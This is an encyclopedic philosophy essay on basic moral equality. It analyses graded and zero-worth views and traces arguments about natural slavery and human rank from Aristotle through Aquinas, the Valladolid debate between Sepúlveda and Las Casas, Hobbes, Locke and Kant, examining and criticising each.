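# Whether all persons have equal moral worth, and whether any human can have none

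## What equal, lesser and zero worth mean

In ethics and political philosophy, the equal worth of persons is the claim that every person matters morally as much as every other, whatever their talents, conduct, wealth or rank. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, takes this to mean that all humans have the same fundamental rights and that the comparable interests of each should count the same when a society sets its policies. Arneson calls these claims platitudes, and nearly everyone now affirms them. But for most of recorded history, writers on ethics and lawmakers routinely ranked slaves, foreigners, women and disabled people below others, or did not count them at all. A few philosophers still deny that all persons are equals.

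"Worth", "value", "status" and "respect" each have several ordinary meanings, and many arguments about equality seem to work only because the meaning of one of these words changes partway through.

### Moral status and persons

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) break this into two conditions: moral agents have obligations about how they treat the being, and they have those obligations for the being's sake. Someone who beats a stranger wrongs the stranger. Someone who slashes a painting may wrong its owner, or people who would have enjoyed looking at it, but does not wrong the painting itself. Philosophers describe this difference by saying that we have duties *to* people and duties *about* paintings.

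Very low moral status still differs from none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of a fingernail, which one needs no reason to clip and throw away. Doing the same to a being with even the slightest status would need some justification.

Full moral status is at the other end, and is ordinarily credited to adult humans. Its main component is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. One may not kill a being with full status to save several others, and the pleasure somebody would take in killing it is not even a weak reason to do so. The presumption may be overridden when a very large number of lives is at stake, though even then there is something to regret. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help such beings and to share goods fairly among them. Full status is by definition the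 highest, so all who have it have it equally, but the definition does not settle who has it.

People usually attribute equal worth to "persons", but that word has more than one meaning. In everyday speech a person is a human being. Philosophers more often follow John Locke, for whom a person was "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and that can think of itself as the same being at different times. DeGrazia and Millum develop this into the idea of a narrative identity, an understanding of oneself as having a life story. Ordinary humans past the toddler years have one and newborns do not. In these philosophical senses, someone can accept that all persons have equal worth while denying that all humans do. Most people accept both claims, and believe that infants, and adults with severe cognitive impairments, have the same full status as anyone else. Philosophers have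 found that belief much harder to defend than the equality of ordinary adults.

### Worth, merit and respect

Inherent worth is the worth a person has regardless of what they achieve, what they deserve or how useful they are. It is easily confused with a person's merit, their usefulness to others, their level of well-being and their rights.

People who believe in inherent worth think it stays the same when a person's usefulness, well-being, merit or rights change. For example, a surgeon who loses the use of her hands and becomes depressed is less useful to patients and has lower well-being, but her merit is unchanged because she is as honest and brave as before. If she recovers her spirits and starts defrauding her insurer, her well-being rises and her merit falls. If she then sells her house, she gives up a right to live in it, which has no bearing on her character. Her inherent worth, on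 this view, is the same throughout.

Confusing well-being with worth is especially harmful. The judgment that a man's life is going badly is about how things are for him. It normally gives other people a reason to help, and it does not imply that his pain matters less than theirs. Rights are also distinct from worth. Steinhoff (2019) argues in *Waldron on the "Basic Equality" of Hitler and Schweitzer* that a man can waive his right to life without making his life less valuable, so killing him would still need a very good justification.

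Merit is the hardest of the four to keep separate from worth, because English uses one word, respect, for the response to both. Stephen Darwall raised the problem in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), in a passage that Lingle quotes in *Rethinking Respect*: "how could respect be something which is due to all persons?" Most people also believe that a person can deserve respect or fail to deserve it. Darwall answered that the word covers two attitudes. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. One can have it for a law, for someone's feelings, or for the fact that someone is a person. Appraisal respect is esteem, a good opinion of someone's character or of how well they do something, and it comes in degrees. A juror may have no esteem for a defendant he thinks is a liar and a bully, but he still owes him a careful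 hearing.

Philosophers often use the distinction, but some are dissatisfied with it. Lingle objects that Darwall never explains why both attitudes are kinds of *respect*, so they may seem to share only a name, and proposes to derive recognition respect for persons from a richer version of appraisal respect. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, prefers to contrast hierarchical with egalitarian respect and treats the hierarchical kind as fundamental.

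Darwall's distinction removes the apparent contradiction between "everyone is owed respect" and "some people deserve more respect than others", but it does not show that everyone is owed the same respect. Recognition respect means giving a person's standing its proper weight, and if standings differed, the proper weights would differ too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect notes that people once took it for granted that some humans had a higher moral standing and so a claim to greater recognition respect. A believer in unequal worth can therefore accept everything Darwall wrote about the two attitudes and add that the unearned kind of worth is unequal as well.

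### Three positions and a rescue

Basic equality is the claim that all persons, or all humans, have the same inherent worth or status. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, lists more than half a dozen rival formulations, such as "equal worth", "equal consideration" and "equal standing", and suggests that they all involve equality in some *basic* moral property. Kirby calls a property basic if people generally have it in the normal course of birth and growth, if they cannot easily lose it or give it to someone else, and if it rarely gives way to other considerations. Merit is not basic in this sense because people often gain and lose it.

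The graded view is opposed to basic equality. On this view, inherent worth comes in degrees and some people have less of it than others. The zero-worth view is that some humans have no inherent worth.

A numerical example helps distinguish equal, lesser and zero worth. Suppose a rescuer can give either 6 units of benefit to A or 10 units to B. The rescuer multiplies each benefit by a weight representing how much that person counts, then chooses the option with the larger result. A's weight is fixed at 1, while B's varies.

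| B's weight | Weighted benefit to A | Weighted benefit to B | The rescuer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | B |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | A |

With equal weights, B gets the help because B has more to gain, not because B is worth more than A. A difference in treatment need not reflect a difference in worth, though people often infer one from the other. A doctor who gives the last dose of a drug to a patient of twenty rather than one of ninety may be thinking only of the years each has left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about humans and rabbits. Even if the two had the same status, the reason to save the human might be much stronger simply because the human loses more by dying.

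At a weight of 0.5, the rescuer passes over B, although B would have gained more. At 0.6 the two results are equal, and above that the rescuer chooses B.

A weight of zero differs in kind from a weight of a half, although the last two rows recommend the same thing. If B stood to gain 13 instead of 10, the half-weighted B would win, by 6.5 to 6, but no increase would be enough for a B who counts for nothing. In general, if A would gain *a*, B would lose *b*, and B has a weight *w* above zero, then B's loss outweighs A's gain whenever *b* is greater than *a* divided by *w*. With a weight of one thousandth, a gain of 1 unit to A can justify a loss to B of up to 1,000 units. With a weight of zero, it can justify any loss, so sparing A a mosquito bite would outweigh B's death under torture. This is true however many people have zero weight: if a million people each lose 1 unit, their losses add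 up to 1,000 at a weight of one thousandth, but to nothing at a weight of zero. If A were not there, the rescuer would still have no reason, for B's own sake, to give B the 10 units, even if doing so required no sacrifice.

Showing that some people have less moral worth than others doesn't show that anyone has none. Steinhoff, who rejects basic equality, illustrates this with banknotes. A ten-dollar bill is worth less than a hundred-dollar bill, but it is still worth something.

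However, if there is a limit to how much one person can lose, a small enough weight works almost like zero, which counts against the graded view. If the limit is 1,000 units and B's weight is one millionth, everything B could lose counts for only 0.001 of a unit. A graded view may therefore be nearly egalitarian or nearly as brutal as the zero-worth view, depending on the figures, and anyone who defends one should give at least rough figures. Philosophers who accept degrees of moral status have seldom done this. They have mostly had the gap between humans and other animals in mind, and have not worked out in detail what each step down would involve.

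Worth might also fall below zero. Steinhoff mentions this possibility for a genocidal dictator but doesn't argue for it. If B's weight were −0.5, the 10 units would count as −5, and the rescuer would have a reason to withhold them even if nobody else needed help. Harming B would be good, considering only the effect on B. Someone who held this view would therefore have a reason to want B to suffer, rather than being indifferent to B's suffering as they would be if they thought B had zero worth.

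### What the weights leave out

The rescuer only distributes benefits, but much of morality concerns what one may *do* to people. Doing something to a person can be wrong even when the benefits outweigh the harms.

DeGrazia and Millum imagine Abe, a former world-class rower who has given up the sport and just become a father. The national Olympic team conscripts him for the good of the country and of rowing, and the training takes him far from the family life he cares about most. If Abe loses 50 units of well-being, ten thousand supporters gain a hundredth of a unit each, for a total of 100, and everyone's interests have a weight of 1, then the sum favours conscripting him. If conscripting Abe is wrong, as DeGrazia and Millum think, it is wrong because he has a right that forbids trading his loss for their gains, not because his interests were given too little weight.

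Equal weight does not guarantee Abe's safety, because a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, can count everybody equally and still sacrifice him. DeGrazia and Millum hold that comparable interests count equally in all beings that can feel, including rodents, but that only some of these beings have the further protection of rights.

Conversely, someone could consistently hold that B has a weight of 0.5 and a right not to be killed. The rescuer may then favour A when sharing out benefits but may not kill B to give A a kidney. Instead of a lower weight, lesser status might mean protection against fewer things, such as pain but not death, or protections that lapse whenever breaching them would do more good overall.

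If B has zero worth, this leeway mostly disappears. One could still have reasons to leave B alone, because B's family would grieve or because people who grew used to hurting B might go on to hurt others. But those reasons are for the sake of the family and the others, so leaving B alone is only a duty about B, like the duty not to slash the painting. It would end if the family stopped caring and nobody else was at risk.

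### Equal to what?

Things are equal when they are the same in some respect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality explains, so calling two people equal does not specify how much worth they have. If A and B both have a weight of 1, they are equals. Raising both weights to 5 keeps them equal and changes no choice between them. If both weights are 0, they are still equals, but a rescuer has no reason to help either. Steinhoff notes that two people could be moral equals "by way of both having no moral worth".

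A person who thinks that nobody matters can thus accept basic equality. Egalitarians believe both that every person has worth and that every person has the same amount, and each claim needs its own argument. Kirby's analysis shows that an argument for the first may not establish the second. Suppose the ability to reason gives moral worth to anything that has it. If all or nearly all humans can reason, then all or nearly all of them have worth. Whether they have *equal* worth is a further question, since some people reason better than others.

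The first of two questions that run through the history of the subject is what could make people's worth equal or unequal. Proposed answers have included reason, virtue, descent, the favour of God and simply being human. For each, we can ask who has it, whether they have it to the same degree, and why it should matter so much.

The second question is what a ranking would permit if it were true. Those who ranked people usually wanted to know whom one might enslave, conquer, confine or sterilize. All of these involve coercion, which means making people act or submit by force or threat. But a lower rank does not by itself justify coercion. A seven-year-old ordinarily has full moral status, and adults may still make her go to school. Steinhoff believes that cats have less worth than people and no rights, but also that nobody may kill a cat for fun. Whether anyone is by nature entitled to rule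 another is a separate question from how much each of them counts. Getting from "B counts for half" to "B must obey A" requires another premise, such as that B will live better under A's direction, or that B's labour belongs to A.

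## Natural slaves and fallen sinners, from Aristotle to 1551

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle (384–322 BC) argued that some people, whom he called natural slaves, live better under a master's direction and that their labour rightly belongs to him. Nearly nineteen centuries later, Spanish theologians were still debating this idea when their king asked whether he could lawfully make war on the inhabitants of the Americas.

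### Aristotle's argument

Borçin (2024), in *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle*, reads Aristotle's chapters on slavery as part of a disagreement with Plato, who had written as though a king, a statesman, the head of a household and a slave-owner all practised one skill. Aristotle thought that ruling free people differed in kind from ruling slaves, so he had to say what a slave is, though slavery was not his main subject.

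Aristotle first defines a natural slave as a human being who by nature belongs to someone else. Such a person is therefore a piece of property, a living tool that the owner uses in carrying on his own life. This definition leaves open whether anyone fits it, and Aristotle goes on to ask whether such people exist and whether slavery is good and just for them.

Aristotle bases his answer on a general principle that in many pairs, one member is fit to rule and the other to obey, and both do better when each keeps to its role. The soul directs the body, humans direct animals and, in his view, men direct women. He writes that some things are marked out to rule or to obey "right from birth".

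A human being would stand in this relation to a master if he shared in reason enough to follow it but did not have it himself. Such a man can understand an instruction and see the point of advice, but he cannot deliberate, or work out for himself what to do and how. Later in the book Aristotle writes that the deliberative part of the soul is completely missing in a slave, undeveloped in a child, and present but without authority in a woman. In his view, the master has the foresight that the slave lacks and needs the work that the slave can do. He concludes that slavery is just for natural slaves and benefits them as well as their masters.

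Aristotle never doubts that these slaves are human. He says it would be absurd to deny them every virtue, "since slaves are human and have a share in reason", and he criticises people who give slaves orders without explanations. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that a master can be friends with a slave as a human being but not as a slave, because a slave is a tool with a soul. So he held a graded view of these people as humans and something close to a zero-worth view of them as slaves, since he thought nobody owes justice to a tool.

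Scholars disagree about whether the defect is inborn. Jill Frank and Richard Bodéüs think the natural slave begins life with the same capacity for reason as everyone else. Frank thinks he fails to use it, while Bodéüs thinks he lacks the education that would have developed it. Frank's best evidence is Aristotle's advice that masters should offer all their slaves freedom as a reward, which seems pointless if slaves cannot improve. Borçin replies that Aristotle describes the difference as present from birth, and that he groups slaves with animals as beings who could never form a city because they have no share in happiness or in a life of choice. Aristotle also calls many free men "slavish" without calling them natural slaves. As for the promised freedom, Borçin thinks a natural slave could earn his living without a master and would lose only the benefit of the master's good judgment.

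Borçin's reading fits the text better, but it makes slavery harder to justify. A man who can look after himself needs an owner much less than one who would starve on his own. On Frank's reading the justification is weaker still, because a man with poor habits needs training, and a life of taking orders is a bad way to learn to deliberate.

### From guidance to ownership

Christopher Frey objects in Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism* that even if some people cannot deliberate at all, that may show only that they need help. It is often sensible to let someone wiser decide for us. Children follow their parents' judgment, and friars vow obedience to a superior, without becoming anyone's property. A person with a severe cognitive impairment might likewise do well to rely on others, though not necessarily for everything, and those who give and receive help could live together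 as equals. Frey thinks Aristotle could have stopped there and defended a kind of caretaking. Instead he made the slave a tool whose every action serves the master's good, and Frey compares an owner who improves his slaves to a butcher sharpening knives.

*Aristotle on Natural Slavery* (El Nabolsy 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle's own premises. Aristotle says that the soul rules the body as a master rules a slave, but that reason rules desire as a king or statesman rules. He holds that desire can listen to reason but has none of its own, and he describes the natural slave in almost the same words. The comparison therefore supports ruling such a person as a king or father would, for that person's good. To justify ruling slaves as a master does, Aristotle would have to compare them to bodies, which have no share in reason, and then he could no longer call them human.

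Aristotle would answer that mastery is good for the slave, but his remarks on this point are hard to reconcile. In the *Ethics* he likens a master to a tyrant who seeks his own benefit, and says that master and slave have nothing in common. In the *Politics* he says that the same thing benefits both. Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, resolves the contradiction by distinguishing a *common* benefit, which two people share, from the *same* benefit, which belongs to a whole and its parts. Aristotle calls the slave a separate but living part of the master's body, so what is good for the master is good for the slave, as a healthy body is good for its hand.

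This makes Aristotle consistent, but it does not justify slavery. People don't have to justify to their hands how they use them, but a slave is another human being, as Aristotle's definition states, and the question was whether slavery is good for the slave. Aristotle admits in the *Politics* that slavery benefits the slave only incidentally. The master has a reason to maintain his slaves because he cannot remain a master if they deteriorate.

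Aristotle's ideal city relies on a large class of slaves or foreign subjects to farm its land while the citizens cultivate virtue. El Nabolsy reports modern estimates that between 15 and 40 per cent of the population of Athens was enslaved. Most of these slaves were not Greek, and Aristotle quotes, with apparent approval, a poet's line that it is proper for Greeks to rule non-Greeks. Yet by his own account natural slaves could not have founded Carthage, in North Africa, whose constitution he counted among the best he knew. He also credited the peoples of Asia with intelligence and skill in crafts.

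El Nabolsy believes that Aristotle considered all non-Greeks natural slaves, even though his own evidence plainly showed otherwise, and that only the interests of slave-owners can explain the mistake. Borçin uses much the same evidence to argue that Aristotle never held this view. Whoever is right, a reader could accept Aristotle's whole theory and still conclude that most of the slaves in Athens were enslaved unjustly.

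### A common humanity and the sinner's place in it

The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens soon after Aristotle's death, taught that all human beings share in reason and belong to one community. Roman jurists wrote that everyone was originally born free and that slavery was contrary to nature, though lawful. Christians added that God made all humans in his image. These claims contradict the doctrine of natural slavery, but they had little effect on the practice of slavery. According to El Nabolsy, none of the ancient thinkers who saw that slavery was unjust called for its abolition.

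If everyone has the same nature, a difference in standing has to come from something else, such as conduct. Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), a Dominican theologian who drew heavily on Aristotle, found such a difference in sin. In *Of Murder*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he asks whether one may kill sinners. He argues that a part exists for the sake of the whole, so a surgeon does well to cut off a limb that is infecting the body. Each person is likewise a part of the community, so if a man's sin makes him dangerous and infectious to it, killing him to protect the common good is praiseworthy.

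Aquinas considers the objection that killing a human being seems evil in itself, and that nobody may do evil for a good end. He replies that a man who sins departs from the order of reason and "falls away from the dignity of his manhood", by which he means being free and existing for one's own sake. On his view, the sinner sinks to the slavish condition of the beasts, and others may dispose of him as is useful. Killing him can then be good, as killing a beast can be.

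This looks like a zero-worth view of grave sinners only if taken alone. Aquinas goes on to consider the argument that if a sinner is like a beast, anybody may kill him, as anybody may kill a wild animal. He rejects it because a sinner, unlike a beast, shares our nature, so only a public authority with charge of the community may condemn him. He later adds that killing a man, considered in himself, is always unlawful, because even in a sinner we should love the nature that God made. In his view, only the common good makes an execution lawful, and nothing permits killing the innocent.

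Elsewhere in the *Summa*, in an article called *Whether the Whole Good of Human Nature can be Destroyed by Sin*, Aquinas argues that it cannot. By this good he means our natural inclination to virtue, which we have because we are rational. Only a rational being can sin, so sin can never remove our rationality, the source of the inclination. It only puts obstacles in the way, as clouds keep light from a transparent body without making it less transparent. A sinner can add obstacles forever, but even the damned keep the inclination, Aquinas says, because otherwise they would feel no remorse.

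Someone can lose human dignity and keep human nature whole if dignity here means a standing that people hold by living according to reason, which is closer to merit than to inherent worth. But losing that standing would not show that others may use the sinner as they would an animal. Aquinas draws that conclusion from the premise that parts exist for the sake of wholes, which has nothing to do with sin. A note in *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his earlier *Summa contra Gentiles*, observes that without limits the surgical argument would also justify lynching and the killing of "lunatics" and troublesome invalids. The annotator treats lost dignity and public judgement as limits that Aquinas added later. On that interpretation, lost dignity determines whom the community may kill, and the danger they pose is the reason for killing them.

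The limits are not entirely secure. Aquinas argues that nobody may kill the innocent because the lives of the righteous preserve and advance the common good. This reason would not protect an innocent man who contributed nothing to that good.

Marcar (2016), in *Another look at Aquinas's Objections to Capital Punishment*, finds a further difficulty. Aquinas holds that we owe love to sinners, because they still have a capacity for happiness, but not to animals, because they have none. Yet he calls the sinners who deserve death "incurable" and says that their friends should stop showing them friendliness. Marcar reads him as suggesting that these people may have lost the capacity for happiness, and cites the philosopher Christian Brugger, who judges the position incoherent. Aquinas could reply that "incurable" is only a prediction about how they will behave. He says that the judge acts out of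 charity and that death will benefit the condemned man if he repents. This reply is consistent with his view of human nature, but it weakens his comparison of sinners with beasts, because beasts cannot repent. Modern theories of forfeited rights mostly drop the comparison and say that wrongdoers lose particular protections.

### The dispute at Valladolid

Aquinas supported his remarks about the sinner with a verse from Proverbs, "The fool shall serve the wise." Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a Spanish humanist who had translated the *Politics*, used the same verse to defend natural slavery in *Democrates Alter*, a dialogue of about 1544 on the wars in the Americas (excerpted in Columbia College's *The New World*). The theologians of Salamanca and Alcalá opposed the book, and the authorities refused to let him print it, so he wrote a shorter defence, the *Apologia*.

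Charles V, the king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, halted the conquests in April 1550 and called a panel of theologians and officials to Valladolid. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, Sepúlveda opened on 15 August with a three-hour speech. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and bishop who had spent nearly fifty years in the Americas, answered for five days. The two men did not debate face to face. *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023) explains that Sepúlveda knew Las Casas's case from a summary by the theologian Domingo de Soto. Sepúlveda answered twelve of Las Casas's objections in writing, and Las Casas had twelve much longer replies ready for the second session in April 1551.

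DeLong's *Disrupting the Discourse of Conquest* sets out Sepúlveda's four grounds for war against the Indians. Sepúlveda argued that they were barbarians who by nature ought to obey wiser people, and that they committed crimes against the law of nature, chiefly idolatry and human sacrifice. He also argued that war would save the people they would otherwise sacrifice, and that it would open the way for Christian preaching.

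**Natural slavery.** In the dialogue, Sepúlveda wrote that the Indians were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults, and almost as inferior as apes are to men, though he left the comparison with apes out of the *Apologia*. He argued that if such people refused to obey, others could justly compel them by war. Las Casas, in *In Defense of the Indians*, answered that Aristotle describes two kinds of barbarian. Those in the first book of the *Politics* are dull-witted, have neither laws nor kings, and cannot govern themselves. Those in the third book may lack writing, but they have lawful governments. Las Casas argued that the Indians could not belong to the first kind, because they had cities, kings, judges, laws and trade long before any Spaniard arrived.

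Las Casas thus did not reject the theory, but denied that it applied to anyone the dispute was about. In the *Apologetic History*, he also argued that natural slaves should be rare, because God's creatures go wrong only in strange and occasional cases, and a whole continent of rational souls cannot be a mistake. Aristotle would have found this argument hard to reject, because he too thought that what happens by nature happens always or for the most part.

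Sepúlveda had considered the cities, but in the dialogue he says they prove only that the Indians "are not bears or monkeys". He treats Mexican institutions as evidence of slavishness, because the people willingly obeyed kings who owned all the land. By this reasoning, Indians showed that they were born to serve when they obeyed their own rulers, and were refusing that service when they resisted the Spanish. If he would have counted any conduct as confirming his view, then the conduct he cited was not evidence for it.

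Showing that a ranking fits no actual people is a powerful objection to using it against a nation, and it does not require refuting the ranking first. But it does not protect the rare individual who does fit. It also depends on facts about the people in question, which a hostile observer may refuse to see.

Las Casas therefore gave a second answer, that even if the Indians were dull and the ranking were true, it would not permit war. In his view, "not even a truly wise man may force an ignorant barbarian to submit". He argued that the law of nature obliges us to do many things that nobody may force us to do, such as becoming virtuous, and that the authorities punish a bad man only if he rebels or harms others. He also asked whether the Romans would have been entitled to share out the Spaniards' ancestors, whom a Roman historian had called barbaric, as labourers and send them down the mines.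 He does not explain in this passage why adults may make a child obey for her own good but may not do the same to a dull adult, and a defender of Sepúlveda would have pressed him on it.

Sepúlveda had already weakened his own principle. A speaker in his dialogue asks whether the throne of Tunis should go to a wiser younger brother instead of a foolish heir. The answer is that by nature it should, but that a prudent doctor does not attempt a cure that would leave the whole body in greater disorder. The same caution would have ruled out the conquest of Mexico. In the first of his twelve replies, Las Casas asked how many people the doctor would be content to see killed, robbed or driven into the mountains, and where "he would draw the line".

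**Crimes against nature.** Spaniards sinned too, so Sepúlveda needed a reason why only the Indians' sins justified war. He argued that a nation breaks the law of nature when it publicly treats a grave sin as no disgrace. Las Casas did not deny that the Indians worshipped idols, but he argued that this gave Spain no right to attack them. In Glanville and colleagues' translation, he replies that God's command to destroy the idolaters of Canaan concerned only those peoples, and that the Israelites could not make war on other idolaters unless those idolaters had injured them. Aquinas's rule about public authority also supports Las Casas, since the king of Spain did not have charge of the community in Mexico before he conquered it.

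Rescuing victims of human sacrifice is the one ground for war that requires no ranking, because it assumes that the lives of Indian victims matter. Las Casas replied that the wars were a worse evil than the sacrifices. He also argued that sacrifice was an understandable mistake, since natural reason tells people to offer God the best thing they have, and nothing in nature is more valuable than a human life. First Things' *In Defense of Human Sacrifice* sums up his view as holding that the practice was an error but not an atrocity. This argument helps to show that the people who performed sacrifices were rational, which is evidence against the ranking. But it does little to answer the case for rescuing the victims, since we may stop a killer who is honestly mistaken. To answer that case, Las Casas had to rely on his claim that the wars were worse, which depends on how many people each practice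 killed.

Sepúlveda and Las Casas both wanted the Indians to become Christians, and both held that nobody can force another person to believe. Sepúlveda allowed that unbelief alone was no cause for war, but he thought missionaries could not do their work until soldiers had subdued the country. Las Casas answered that Christ had told his followers to win people over gently, and that an invasion would frighten people away from the faith. He accepted that the Spanish monarchs could hold supreme jurisdiction over the Indies if they established it through peaceful preaching, so he was not defending equal authority between nations.

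The judges declared no winner. At least one did not give his opinion until 1557, and the conquests continued. In 1573 Philip II issued an ordinance on new discoveries that banned the word "conquest" and recommended "pacification" instead. *Democrates Alter* remained unprinted, and according to the School of Salamanca, an online collection of sources, the *Apologia* was the only printed statement of Sepúlveda's colonial thought until the early twentieth century.

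The doctrine of natural slavery survived the dispute intact. Keeping the book from the press did not refute it, and Las Casas had accepted that Aristotle's natural slaves could exist and argued that the Indians were not among them. The judges' question was about wars against the Indians, so a ruling either way would not have freed the Africans whom slavers were already bringing to the Americas.

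## Natural equality and its exceptions, from Hobbes to Kant

In *Leviathan* (1651), a century after the dispute at Valladolid, Thomas Hobbes rejected the idea of natural slavery. He criticized Aristotle for dividing people into those fit to command and those fit to serve, as though intelligence rather than agreement made some people masters and others servants. Hobbes wrote that very few people are so foolish that they would not rather govern themselves, and that those who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight the rest.

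### Hobbes and equality of power

Hobbes concedes that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but he thinks the differences are too small for anyone to claim a benefit that others cannot claim as well. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or joining with others in the same danger. He finds people even more equal in mind than in strength, setting aside science, which few have. He thinks prudence is only experience, which people gain equally in equal time in whatever they equally apply themselves to. He adds that nearly everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign of a fair distribution. The remark is witty but a poor argument for equality, because people who lacked wisdom could also be satisfied if they failed to notice the lack.

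Hobbes's argument about killing is better, but it concerns how dangerous people are to each other. When two people want the same thing and each has a fair hope of getting it, they become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. Without a government they live in a state of war, in which nothing is unjust and everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body". This right is only a liberty, so nobody else has a duty to respect it. For Hobbes, people therefore owe each other nothing at first. They acquire duties by giving up some of this liberty on condition that others do the same, and it is rational for them to do so because the war threatens them all.

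Hobbes also had a theory of human worth, in which people are unequal. In an earlier chapter, *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, he defines a man's worth as his price, or "so much as would be given for the use of his power". The buyer sets this price, however highly the man rates himself. An able general is worth a great deal in wartime and much less in peace, while an honest judge is worth more in peace. Dignity is the value the state puts on someone by giving him offices and titles. On this account, a man whose services nobody wants has no worth, even though his ability to kill still makes him the natural equal of others.

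Hobbes argues that people should acknowledge each other as equals even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This gives a conqueror a good reason to bargain with a nation that can fight back, but no reason to bargain with one that cannot. Infants and bedridden people threaten nobody, so on this argument nobody needs to acknowledge them as equals to secure peace.

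### Locke's equals and the forfeited life

John Locke (1632–1704) thought that people have duties to each other even without a government. In his *Second Treatise on Civil Government* (1690), he describes people's natural state as one in which "all the power and jurisdiction is reciprocal", so nobody has more of either than anyone else. He argues that creatures of the same species, born with the same faculties, have no natural superiors unless God plainly appoints one. This is a claim about equal authority. Locke allows that age, virtue and talent may give some people precedence over others, but not a right to rule them.

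Locke argues that all human beings are God's workmanship and therefore his property, so none of them may destroy another or use another as if people existed for each other's purposes, as Locke thinks animals exist for ours. A reader who doesn't share this theology is left with our common species and faculties, and Locke makes exceptions for people who lack the faculties. He says children are born *to* equality but not *in* it, and their parents govern them until they can reason. People who never become able to reason remain under the government of others for life. He describes this government as a duty of care that gives parents no power to treat a child as property.

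Locke treats wrongdoers much more harshly. In his state of nature, anyone may punish a breach of natural law. A man who forms a settled plan to kill another enters a state of war with him, and Locke holds that the intended victim may kill him as he might kill "a wolf or a lion", because such men follow no rule except force. He extends this to a thief who only wants a purse, reasoning that someone who uses force to get a person into his power may go on to take everything else. Aquinas had also compared grave sinners to beasts, but he allowed only a public authority to kill them, while Locke leaves the decision to any private person where there is no government.

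Locke then moves from killing to slavery. He argues that a man cannot sell himself into slavery, because he has no power over his own life and so cannot give that power to another. But he can forfeit his life by an act that deserves death, such as fighting in an unjust war. His captor may then put off killing him and make him work instead. Locke holds that this does the captive no injury. He adds that a captive who finds slavery worse than death can resist and make his master kill him.

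Self-defence does not justify keeping a captive for thirty years, because a man in chains is no longer dangerous. Locke also has to claim that the captive deserves to die. But a wolf can't deserve anything, so comparing the captive to a wolf doesn't support this claim. If he is guilty under the law of reason, he is still subject to that law, and so he is still the kind of being that Locke said nobody may use. Locke could reply that guilt takes away a man's rights without changing his nature. This view is more plausible and doesn't depend on the comparison with a wolf, but Locke would still have to explain why someone who loses his right not to be killed in a fight should also lose every other right permanently.

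Locke's own conditions would have ruled out most of the slavery of his time. He gives a just conqueror power only over those who took part in the unjust war, and none over their wives and children. Africans kidnapped by raiders had forfeited nothing, and neither had anyone born on a plantation. Yet Locke was secretary to the Lords Proprietors of Carolina and to the Council for Trade and Plantations, and University of Maryland's *A Political Treatise for the Ages* suggests reading his chapter on slavery with those posts in mind. The colony's constitution of 1669, to which he contributed, gave every freeman absolute power over his black slaves.

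### Price and dignity

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) looked for a reason to respect people that depended neither on the danger they pose nor on who owns them. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he starts by observing that the things we want have worth only if somebody wants them. In a world without smokers, a cigar would be worthless. If all worth were conditional in this way, no moral principle could bind everyone, since a person could escape it by ceasing to want the thing it served. So if a moral principle does bind everyone, something must have worth whether or not anyone wants it. Kant calls such a thing an end in itself.

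Kant argues that rational nature is an end in itself. Each person, he says, necessarily thinks of his own existence in this way, and so does every other rational being, on the same grounds. If I claim this status because I can reason, I therefore cannot deny it to you, who can reason too. He concludes that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By humanity he means, roughly, the capacity to set ends for oneself and pursue them according to reason. *Respect-Worthiness and Dignity* (Hay 2012) explains that such an end limits which other ends we may adopt and what we may do to achieve them; it is not something we should try to produce as much of as possible.

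Kant then distinguishes between price and dignity. Whatever has a price can be replaced by something of equal value. Skill and diligence have a market price, and wit and imagination have what he calls a fancy price, because other people enjoy them. A thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Hobbes's general has a price in Kant's sense. If he dies during a campaign and an equally able general takes over, the army still has everything it was paying for. But on Kant's view, someone who killed the general could not make up for the murder by supplying another person, however excellent.

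It follows that the worth of persons can't be an ordinary quantity. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, then three people like B are worth more than A, and five are worth exactly as much as two people like A. For any two finite amounts above zero, some number of the smaller will add up to at least as much as the larger, so a scale of this kind gives each person an equivalent. For Kant, then, giving everyone the same amount is as much a mistake as giving people different amounts, because if A and B are each worth 10, either is an exact replacement for the other.

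Calling each person's worth infinite does not help either. Five lives would then be worth no more than one, because infinity added to infinity is still infinity, and a one-in-a-million risk of death would be infinitely bad.

A Kantian will therefore say that asking how much a person is worth is asking about her price. We can sensibly ask how much her work is worth, or even her company, but asking this about the person herself assumes that she is the kind of thing that can be traded for something else. Having dignity means not being that kind of thing. This objection applies to the graded view no matter how much worth its defenders assign to each person.

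One good reply for a defender of the graded view is that things can be ranked even if their values don't add up. In a dictionary, every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, however many B-words there are. The worth of persons might be ordered this way, so that no number of lower people would equal a higher one. This would be a horrible ranking, worse than one that counted a lower person as half a higher one, but the argument about addition does not rule it out. Kant could answer that if we may sacrifice a lower person for a higher one, we are treating the higher one as a sufficient replacement, and so the lower person has a price. That seems right, but it shows only that the lower person would lack dignity. To rule out the ranking, Kant still has to show that everyone has dignity.

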